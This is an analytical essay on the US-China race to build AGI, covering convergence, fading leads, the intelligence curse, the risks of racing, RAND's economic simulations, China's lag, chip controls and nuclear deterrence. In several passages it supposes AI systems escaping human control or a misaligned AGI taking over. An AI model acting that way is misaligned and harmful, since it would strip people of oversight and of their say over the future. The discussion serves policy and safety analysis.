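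Convergence makes origin less important only if the shared parts of training matter more than the parts each company or government chooses for itself, which experiments comparing models can test. Even then, origin would still matter if what the systems shared was obedience, because two governments could use equally obedient systems for different ends. For origin to matter less, the systems would need shared values of their own that limited what their owners could do with them, and a government that discovered such limits would probably try to train them away.

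### Leads that fade

Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison became rich, but this did not make the United States ruler of the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Toyota and Tesla followed Karl Benz and Henry Ford into carmaking. AI could spread even more easily than cars did, because researchers publish ideas and change jobs, spies can steal a model's trained parameters, and rivals can train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

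Alexander argues that we remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. When the United States developed it, other countries still had planes that were only somewhat less stealthy. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI, and it can steal the technology and catch up.

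The argument that rivals will catch up works only if they can copy a system before its owner uses it to gain a lasting advantage. Alexander recognizes one exception, which is that if AI improved itself fast enough, China might be six months ahead of the United States one evening and have fusion power and starships the next morning. But he argues that an AI changing so quickly would almost certainly escape control, because nobody would have time to find and correct its faults. Advocates of a national winner therefore face a dilemma, since rivals catch up if progress is slow and nobody controls the result if it is very fast.

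The dilemma is serious, but AI could also progress at a speed between the two extremes. Aschenbrenner imagines progress fast enough for a lead of months or a few years to be decisive, yet slow enough for the leading country to pause and fix problems. Alexander thinks AI is unlikely to cause such an explosion of progress and still remain aligned, but he does not show that this is impossible. The case for a national winner depends heavily on progress falling within this middle range.

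Copying also removes only the advantage of being first. If the United States built AGI and China followed two years later, the order might make little difference in the end. But people in the two countries would still live under different governments, each with AGI, and their lives could be very different. How quickly rivals catch up is an empirical question.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

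*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) begins with the resource curse, in which many states funded by oil or minerals treat their citizens badly. Such a state can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing much else, so it gains little from an educated and healthy population. A state funded by taxes on workers and businesses has more reason to build schools, and workers can threaten it by going on strike.

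Drago and Laine fear that AGI would have the effects of oil on a much larger scale. Companies would replace their workers with AI, and governments would come to depend on income from AI instead of from people. Governments would then have much less reason to invest in citizens, who would also lose their bargaining power. Leaders in both Washington and Beijing would face these incentives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human workers, soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases have less effect. Competition makes this hard to stop, since a company or country that keeps people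 in jobs that AI does better may fall behind. Those who profit from AI can then use their wealth to influence politics and block laws that would protect human roles. Humanity could permanently lose its influence this way even if no AI plans to seize power.

Drago and Laine worry mostly about a small group that stays in charge while everyone else becomes unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues think even the powerful may eventually lose their influence. Both arguments can start from AI systems that do roughly what their users ask, unlike scenarios in which a superintelligence escapes.

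These arguments assume that governments treat people well mainly because they need them. This is partly true, but institutions matter as well. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund. A country that has working courts and elections when AGI arrives might likewise tax AI and share the proceeds. If such institutions can survive the change, the country's political system would still make a difference.

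Alexander starts from a similar idea but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uyghurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such fear, and AI would have made the world so rich that letting everyone live well would cost almost nothing. Alexander therefore thinks anyone who is not a sadist would be a good enough ruler, including Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg. He does not think that switching from one of them to another is worth a lower chance of survival.

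Alexander expects secure rulers to have no reason for cruelty, while Drago and Laine expect them to have no reason for generosity. Both could be right, in which case a ruler's behavior would depend largely on what the ruler wanted. Today, the need for workers, taxes and public support helps make governments alike. Removing that need could make the character of whoever is in charge more important than it has ever been. This seems to me the most serious weakness in arguing that origin can be ignored because rulers will no longer depend on their people.

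### Why the four do not form one argument

These mechanisms describe different futures, so they can't simply be added together into an overwhelming case against caring about origin. The argument from instrumental convergence applies if humans lose control of AI, while the intelligence curse applies if some humans largely keep it. The argument from copying is that no one will have the lasting lead that makes origin seem so important, but copying won't help if an uncontrolled superintelligence takes over before anyone can copy it.

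These arguments fit together better as answers to different possibilities. If humans lose control of AGI, origin no longer matters. If they keep control but rivals soon catch up, being first matters little. If they keep control and the lead lasts, similar systems and similar pressures on rulers may still produce similar results. Anyone who believes that origin matters greatly must think it reasonably likely that humans keep control, that the lead lasts, that the AI serves its owner, and that one owner would use it much better than the other. This combination is demanding, which is the best point in favour of the convergence argument. But doubt about each condition only makes the combination less likely, and origin would be irrelevant only if one condition were certain to fail.

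### The game of chicken

David Manheim and Isaac Dunn disagreed about this in a forum discussion of the Chinese citizen's question. Manheim compared the race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. He said that if he was stuck in one of the cars, he did not care which driver was accelerating, since an uncontrolled superintelligence from China would kill him just as an American one would.

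Several readers thought Manheim was claiming that disaster was certain. He replied that he could oppose the race, and call it a game of chicken, while being quite uncertain about the outcome. Dunn answered that unless extinction or something equally bad was nearly certain, it was still worth considering who might end up controlling a superintelligence. Manheim said that even if the chance of extinction were "only" a coin flip, which he considered wildly optimistic for a system built today, nobody should flip the coin, and discussing who should was a bad idea. Dunn agreed that the risk would be unacceptable and said a much smaller one would be too.

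Dunn is right about whether origin matters. If there is a real chance that someone will control a superintelligence, it can matter who that is. Manheim's stronger point is that nobody should build one, and Dunn accepts this. A person can consistently hold that view and still have a preference about what happens if someone does build one.

The invented values from the first section can show how much difference the mechanisms make. They were 100 for a safe American victory, 60 for a safe Chinese one and 0 for loss of control. Suppose also that if the lead fades, the result is worth 80 whoever was first. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

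| Assumptions | America first | China first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of control, lasting lead | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Chance of control falls to 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Lead fades in half the cases where control holds | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Similar systems and pressures halve the gap between victories, to 90 and 70 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 5 |

Origin still matters in the last row, but much less. Suppose someone could turn a certain Chinese victory into a certain American one, but doing so would lower the chance of control. In the first row, this would be worthwhile unless the chance of control fell from 90% to below 54%. In the last row, it would be worthwhile unless the chance fell from 50% to below about 44%. A person could therefore keep the same preference between the two countries but be willing to risk far less for it.

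Manheim also said that he considered a 5% and a 6% chance of success too similar, and too dire, to choose between. With a 5% chance of control and a lasting lead, the difference between the two victories is only 2 points. If we multiply every value by a million because the whole future is at stake, the difference between the countries grows, but so does the harm from any added danger, since losing control would mean losing that same future.

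These numbers assume that loss of control is the worst possible result. An Australian in the same discussion said he would rather risk an unaligned superintelligence than have either government in charge forever. Someone who felt this way about only one government would have much more reason to care about origin. For example, if a Chinese victory were worth −100, the difference at a 5% chance of control would be 10 points instead of 2.

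## The case that the race is the greater danger

A person can believe that it matters enormously which country builds AGI first and still think that no country should race for it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the beliefs that lead people to favour a race, and argue that anyone who holds those beliefs should expect racing to endanger the country that does it.

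Katzke and Futerman grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. A state would have little to win without that advantage, and it might have no rival to race against if other governments didn't recognize the advantage or act on it. They write about superintelligence because AGI alone might strengthen a country only gradually, as its economy adopted the technology, and other countries could then keep up. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in power and a way to defeat nuclear weapons.

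They derive three dangers from these premises: war between great powers, loss of control, and the end of the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. A country would have to avoid all three for winning the race to be worthwhile.

### Why a threatened state may attack first

Nuclear weapons protect China even if the United States could defeat it in an all-out war, because no American president would accept losing a major city to win. If Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would remove this protection, they would have a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories the project needed before it was finished, because they would expect to be at America's mercy afterwards. American leaders would have the same reason to attack if China were ahead.

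Katzke and Futerman argue that a country might attack a nuclear-armed rival in the hope of keeping the war small. A cyberattack or a conventional strike on a few sites could remove the leading country's advantage, and that country would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders consider domination as bad as destruction and give the American project a 60% chance of success. A strike that would certainly stop the project, but had a 30% chance of escalating into nuclear war, would look safer to them than waiting. It would look riskier than waiting if they gave the project only a 20% chance. The temptation to attack therefore grows as the project gets closer to success.

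A rival could also try to steal the technology, and if it succeeds, the leader has no lasting advantage. Security good enough to prevent theft removes the rival's peaceful way of keeping up and gives it more reason to attack. Strict security may also concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

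- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- It might hide its progress. But the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff that China would probably notice.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

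An American lead long enough to allow a pause may also be long enough to convince China that it is about to lose. This is a problem for the argument that a large lead would let the United States slow down and be careful.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first possibility too quickly. Aschenbrenner did not claim that China was already racing, only that it probably would. A country could reasonably want to get far ahead before its rival understood the stakes. It would be hard to do this quietly, though. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but the U.S.-China commission proposed its successor in a published report to Congress. Katzke and Futerman also point to Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which gives Chinese and Russian leaders a clear reason to fear for their security.

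A fourth possibility is that a rival sees the danger, expects to lose and still does not attack. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed country over activity that appears harmless. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think either country might risk nuclear war to avoid domination, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. Preventive war seems less likely than Katzke and Futerman's premises imply, because real governments may never be as well informed as those premises require.

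A race could also lead to war even if no country set out to stop a rival from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country might put its nuclear forces on a hair trigger if it merely believed that AI had revealed their location. Drones could do great damage without crossing any recognized nuclear red line, and the victim might eventually feel compelled to respond with force. Military AI could leave leaders with less time to think or to use a hotline. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A race would also aggravate the existing dispute over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

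These paths to war are more plausible than a deliberate strike on data centres because they require only fear and error. It is harder to say how much racing contributes to them, since armies would adopt AI even without a race. AI might also make war less likely by improving leaders' judgement or helping countries monitor arms agreements.

### Why a decisive system would be hard to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who believe a superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of it, though they take no position on how likely that is. A system that could overpower every other country's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. It would also have to outclass every other leading AI system. When rivals are close behind, this requires extremely rapid improvement, probably through an intelligence explosion.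 A method that controls one system may fail on a successor that is many times more capable, and developers would have little time to find another.

This resembles Alexander's dilemma, in which rivals catch up if progress is slow, and if it is fast, nobody controls the result. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a pace in between. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to doubt that even this middle range is safe, because if one country pulled ahead gradually, the others would see it coming and have time to steal its technology or attack. Their argument narrows the middle range but does not eliminate it, since the leader would also have time to guard its secrets and defend its data centres.

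Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an argument about research time, using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range, while other AI research advances the frontier.

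Suppose each generation of models normally leads for a year before a better one replaces it. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have six months to study each generation and use it for safety work. This weakens the argument that faster progress helps safety research by providing better systems to study sooner. The shorter time would not matter if safety research also doubled its pace, which might happen if AI did most of it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to direct people and AI labour toward capability instead.

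### What racing does at home

Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that the small group controlling an American superintelligence would dominate other Americans too, as the commenter sanyer feared. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the group's goodwill.

One possible protection would be an AI system that put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal commands. Designing one would require political and ethical decisions as well as technical work. A race leaves little time for either, and secrecy would keep the public and most of its representatives out of the decisions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that even a careful process could make superintelligence compatible with democracy. If they are right, slowing down would not be enough, though racing would still make the problem worse.

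This danger matters most to people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy. Someone who only wants their own country to dominate could accept the danger.

A race can weaken democratic control long before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must remove safety rules now to beat its rivals and can write better ones after it wins. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that state rules could harm national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, despite its emphasis on safety, urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

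Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, although he admits the evidence is more circumstantial because the government debates its policies in private. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, while keeping security assessments and strict controls on content. Each government can then point to the other's leniency as a reason for its own. Some of the rules they give up might reduce cyberattacks or make it harder to build biological weapons, and these dangers extend beyond the country that deregulates.

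Abiri's examples show that politicians and companies use the race to argue against regulation. They are weaker evidence that this argument determines policy, since Congress did not enact the ban and many Democrats argued that good rules would strengthen American leadership. Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose regulation, and might have found another argument if they could not have pointed to China.

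### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the case against racing does not depend on any single disaster. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

1. A misaligned AGI takes over.
2. A person or group uses an aligned AGI to dominate the world for bad ends.
3. A country starts a war to prevent its rival from obtaining AGI.
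4. Rapid changes damage one part of society after another, until the damage spreads and society collapses beyond recovery.
5. People gradually hand over power to AI systems that do what their users ask, until humans no longer control society.

These risks rest on largely different assumptions, so rejecting one risk gives little reason to reject the others. Someone confident that AGI will obey its owners, for example, should worry less about a takeover but perhaps more about what those owners will do. The combined risk can also be large even if each risk is small. If the five risks were independent and each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%. If racing raised each to 5%, the combined chance would rise to about 23%.

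Alignment would remove only the danger of a misaligned AGI taking over. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which AI can help with but can't complete on its own. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and they need information that a racing developer would keep secret. Any of these catastrophes could also happen years after the first AGI is built. A country that won the race safely might still lose control of a later system, or a dictator might take control of its AGI. President Trump's claim that winning would help to address the risks therefore needs more support than he gave it.

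In their 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: war, loss of control and being overtaken. Katzke and Futerman also emphasize the first two. The third arises because at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. If China has not yet committed to reaching superintelligence first, American racing may persuade it to do so. The United States would then face a more determined rival and might lose a contest it could have avoided. This danger should matter even to someone who cares only about American victory and thinks AI is perfectly safe.

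In the same paper, Rendall and colleagues criticize the claim that America could use a large lead to make AI safe. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the lead was growing, and that the United States could afterwards persuade or force China to accept safety rules. They also doubt that the Trump administration would want such rules, since it has shown little concern about alignment.

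### How much danger a better chance of winning can justify

Another example with invented numbers shows when racing stops being worthwhile. Suppose the preferred country's victory is worth 1, its rival's is worth 0.5 and loss of control is worth 0. Without racing, humans keep control with probability 0.9 and the preferred country has a 0.8 chance of being first, which gives an expected value of 0.81. Racing raises the preferred country's chance of being first to 0.9, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of keeping control stays above about 0.85.

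The expected value without racing is 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. If racing changes the chance of keeping control to *c*, the expected value with racing is *c* × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.853. Racing therefore pays only if it lowers the chance of keeping control by less than about 4.7 percentage points. The limit depends on how bad the rival's victory would be:

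| Value of the rival's victory | Expected value without racing | Chance of control at which racing breaks even | Largest reduction that racing can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.853 | 4.7 points |
| 0.9 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.9 points |

Even someone who considers a rival's victory as bad as losing control should accept at most 10 percentage points of added danger. The limit is low because the preferred country is already likely to win. If racing instead raised that country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, someone who valued a rival's victory at 0.5 could accept about 19 points. A country that is already ahead therefore has much less reason to take risks than one that expects to lose.

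The example leaves out several of the dangers described above:

- It has no war. If racing did not affect control at all but added a chance of a war as bad as losing control, it would pay only if that chance were below about 5.3%.
- It assumes that racing does not damage the winner. If secrecy and concentrated power reduced the value of the preferred country's victory from 1 to below about 0.94, racing would not pay even if it added no other danger.
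- It ignores the rival's response. If the rival raced too and the preferred country's chance of winning stayed at 0.8, any added danger would make racing a mistake.

The example leaves out some arguments for racing. An earlier AGI might bring medical and economic benefits sooner. A rival's victory might also be worse than losing control, which would make its value negative and raise the limit above 10 points. The example also assumes that both countries are equally likely to keep control of what they build.

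### If the rival is less careful

That last assumption is the one an advocate of racing should dispute. If the more careful country holds back, a less careful one may build AGI first. The world would then face the danger that restraint was meant to avoid, and the careful country could no longer do anything about it. Suppose the rival in the example keeps control with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, and racing lowers both countries' chances by the same number of points. The largest reduction at which racing is still justified then rises from 4.7 to about 6.3 points. If the rival were certain to lose control, whatever either country did, the limit would be 10.

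An example from Katzke and Futerman supports the reply. Suppose the United States could build a superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which the United States regards as the worst possible outcome. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it knows that doing so might end the human race.

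Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China could change the odds, without asking either government to put humanity before its own country. If an agreement brought the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10%, the United States would be safer holding back. The comparison also omits war. If building the system added more than an 11% chance of a war that the United States would not survive, restraint would be safer even without an agreement. They call this a trust dilemma, because each country would prefer restraint if it expected the other to hold back too.

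Abiri replies that a careful country does not keep a dangerous technology from careless ones just by inventing it first. If it hurries and neglects security, others can steal its system and remove the safeguards. This is a good reason to protect AI systems from theft, but a country could accept this argument and still race, with better security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that if a rival is already racing, most of the danger may exist whatever the other country does. They take no position on what a country should do in the worst case, where its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because each country's decision affects the other's. A country that races gives its rival evidence that restraint is hopeless, which may lead the rival to race too. Their case against racing is therefore strongest while the rival is undecided.

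A country can still make a careless rival less dangerous. No government wants its enemy to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment methods even without a treaty. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

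## Whether being first would give lasting power

The first country to build AGI would begin with a lead of months, or at most a few years. A rival can wait out a lead that stays this short, so being first gives lasting power only if the lead grows or if the leading country quickly uses it to do something the rival can't reverse.

A lead can grow fastest through AI research. Suppose a country is six months ahead when it builds AGI, and that AGI doubles the speed of its research. By the time the rival builds AGI, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace. If the rival's research then speeds up too, the lag is still six months, but the gap in ability between their systems has doubled. If each new system speeds up research more than the last one did, the gap keeps growing, even though the rival is never more than six months behind.

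The leading country could also gain lasting power more slowly, through profits. A country that sells more AI services can buy more chips, run more AI and learn from how customers use it. If its economy also grows faster than its rival's, it can spend more every year on both data centres and weapons. A country ten times richer than its rival could spend ten times as much on weapons with the same share of its income.

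### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, models when such a lead would last. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's strengths reinforce one another, so that the income gap widens and no policy available to the follower can close it in time. This advantage gives the leader the resources to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

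His model tracks three gaps between two economies: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap normally shrinks as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps can also widen one another, because better AI is useful for more work, wider use provides data that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware.

When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, two equations determine the result:

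- yearly change in the technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × use gap;
- yearly change in the use gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × use gap.

*a* and *d* are the rates at which each gap changes by itself, and they are negative if copying shrinks the gap. *b* and *c* are the rates at which each gap adds to the other. Suppose that both gaps are the same size and that copying removes 20% of each every year. If each gap also adds 10% to the other, both shrink and the follower catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year. When copying shrinks both gaps, the leader pulls away if *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*, so it can pull away without an intelligence explosion. If *a* is positive, a lead in technology grows by itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion, and the leader always pulls away.

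A shortage of chips or electricity slows the leader, but it may also protect its lead. If the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage holds the follower back more.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and ran each case with fast and with slow investment. The ranges in the table cover both investment speeds.

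| Head start | Gap closes over time | Leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining simulations the gap was widening, but slowly. After 20 years the leader in these was on average only about 30% richer.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up, which depended on the feedback between the gaps. In this model, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would fade if copying were strong enough, and a three-month lead could become permanent if copying were weak.

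About half of all the simulations ended with a hundredfold gap, but that share mostly reflects how often they assumed an intelligence explosion, so it isn't a 50% forecast. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 2,500 of the simulations assumed that a technology lead is self-reinforcing. Of these, 1,942, or nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, about 5%, and the follower caught up in more than half.

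That assumption rests on a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from evidence that better software doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. He supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to the growth rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5, the top of his range. The quarter is a guess, and the two sides of this debate disagree about it.

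Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer than the follower. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of his two policies limited the leader's chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped in both scenarios.

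The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that AGI replaces human workers perfectly and always does what its owners want, that countries form no alliances, and that the two economies don't trade goods with each other. It also assumes that copying closes the same fraction of a gap however large the gap is. Sytsma notes that if a bigger gap gave the follower more to copy, the leader's advantage would eventually stop growing, though it might be enormous by then. The simulations are strong evidence that a small lead could become permanent, but much weaker evidence that it would.

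### How far behind China is

Estimates of the current lag differ. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis in 2026, Graylin puts it at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, attributes the figure to "recent market data" but doesn't explain the calculation. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lag at at least several months.

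The difficulty is partly that people compare different things. Graylin reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. Test scores measure ability, but a gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference if the hardest questions are the ones that matter. He also reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Usage measures popularity, which depends heavily on price.

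Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally at translating documents, writing routine code and answering customers, but that American models are still clearly ahead in reasoning and using tools. The tasks on which the two are close matter for sales. Lasting power depends more on how well each country's AI can do AI research, and a model could be excellent at customer service but useless for research.

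The gap between open-weight and closed models is also different from the gap between the two countries. Many leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so the two comparisons often involve the same models. But ByteDance's Doubao, a Chinese chatbot with more than 100 million daily users, is closed. Open models are also usually much smaller than closed ones, because their developers want people to be able to run them on their own machines. Comparing the best open model with the best closed one therefore partly measures differences in size and business strategy.

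Comparisons of public models also leave out those that companies haven't released to the public. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a ranking of public models would have omitted one of America's strongest. China's real lag could be longer than the public one if American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do.

Finally, how much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. The same lag would matter far more once AI had sped up research.

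### What rivals can copy

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the easiest way to catch up because it saves much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. But a rival can only learn from a model it can access, and by then the leader may be training the next one. Distillation alone is therefore more likely to keep a rival close behind than to put it ahead.

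A leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model private, but it then loses what it would learn from customers and the income from selling access, which pays for more chips. In Sytsma's terms, this protects the leader's technology gap but weakens the processes that would widen it.

Graylin doubts the House Homeland Security Committee's conclusion that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that most laboratories distil from their own models and from one another's. American companies can often detect Chinese copying because users have to go through the companies' servers, but Chinese companies can't see what American developers do with open models on their own machines. The American company Cursor presented as its own an advanced coding model that turned out to be an adapted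 version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But publishing many papers is only indirect evidence about how Chinese companies trained particular models, since both countries can do original research and also copy.

Theft can close the gap much faster. A spy who takes a model's trained parameters, or weights, gets the finished system, including abilities that the owner has never released. Rivals can also get a finished system legally if its developer publishes the weights. Hiring away researchers or reading their papers is slower, but it also teaches the rival how to build the next system.

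A country that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. If both countries had the same AGI and used all their chips to run it, the United States would have about seven times as many AI workers as China. That might be enough for it to pull ahead again, particularly if those workers did AI research. Chips are the strongest reason to think an American lead could last even if its secrets leaked.

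Controls on chips may not preserve this advantage indefinitely. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. By the time Graylin wrote, Chinese companies had apparently bought none, because their government required them to get its approval first. Graylin sees this as China slowing its own laboratories. It could also be an effort to protect Chinese chipmakers, which he says are one or two generations behind. Chinese developers have already trained some models on domestic chips.

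The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the controls also cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less money for research. China has retaliated by banning exports of some critical minerals and rare earths. This matters for Sytsma's scenarios because a follower that controls materials the leader needs could slow the leader's investment in hardware.

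### The case that there is no finish line

Many sceptics think it is a mistake to look for a winner. Kahl divides the competition into several contests: building the best models, controlling chips and data centres, setting the technology that other countries use, and putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. Success in one does not guarantee success in the others. He expects American companies to sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper AI around the world and use it in machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races, including one to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption.

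Graylin thinks the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. He argues that models are becoming a commodity and that the lead changes constantly. The most popular model among Cursor users changed nearly every month in 2025. When good models are cheap, a country gains more by using AI well than by inventing it. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them.

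Graylin also argues that a lead of a few months would disappear before an army could use it. American certification of a model for secret military work can take more than a year. According to reports he cites, planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A country could skip the tests and attack at once, but he expects that even a successful attack on China's infrastructure would bring devastating retaliation.

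Dan Wang, in the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to speak of "winning the AI future". For the United States, that would mean building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies to use AI. Jeffrey Ding's evidence that earlier technologies spread slowly supports this view. Triolo argues that American policy gives too much weight to a hypothetical superweapon and too little to better medicine and cleaner energy, which China could enjoy without harming anyone.

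These arguments fit today's AI well but are less convincing for AGI, because AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. A factory owner now needs engineers to redesign production around a new tool, but an AGI might do the redesign. The owner would still have to wait for machines, permits and electricity, so adoption would not be instant, but past technologies may be a poor guide to how long it would take.

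Evidence that leads fade is also easy to misread. Graylin mentions that GPT-5.5, a public OpenAI model, soon matched Mythos in cybersecurity. Because both models are American, the example shows that one company's lead over another can vanish quickly, but it doesn't show how soon a Chinese company will have the same ability.

The absence of a finish line would not prevent a permanent advantage either. In Sytsma's model, which has no finish line, wide use of AI helps one economy grow faster until the other can't catch up. If China puts AI to work faster, it might pull away even if an American company builds AGI first. The sceptics give good reasons to doubt that the first inventor will win, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody will.

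### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Even if one country became vastly richer and better armed than its rival, it would dominate the rival only if it could overcome the rival's nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably could not. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

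Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy those cities even while losing the war. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Neither America's wealth nor its thousands of extra warheads make invading North Korea safe. If this remained true, even a country with an economy 100 times larger than a nuclear-armed rival's could not conquer that rival.

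To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons, and hit them all at about the same time. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Better AI could improve these odds, but nobody could test the whole operation in advance, and the defender could add decoys. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

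A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, which a machine can't predict. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, partly because of American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move them to large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. Hacking might disable an enemy's communications, but probably only temporarily, and the enemy could protect itself by disconnecting important systems and using codes on paper.

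Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders. But he argues that we can't plan sensibly if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine. If an AI had godlike abilities, racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

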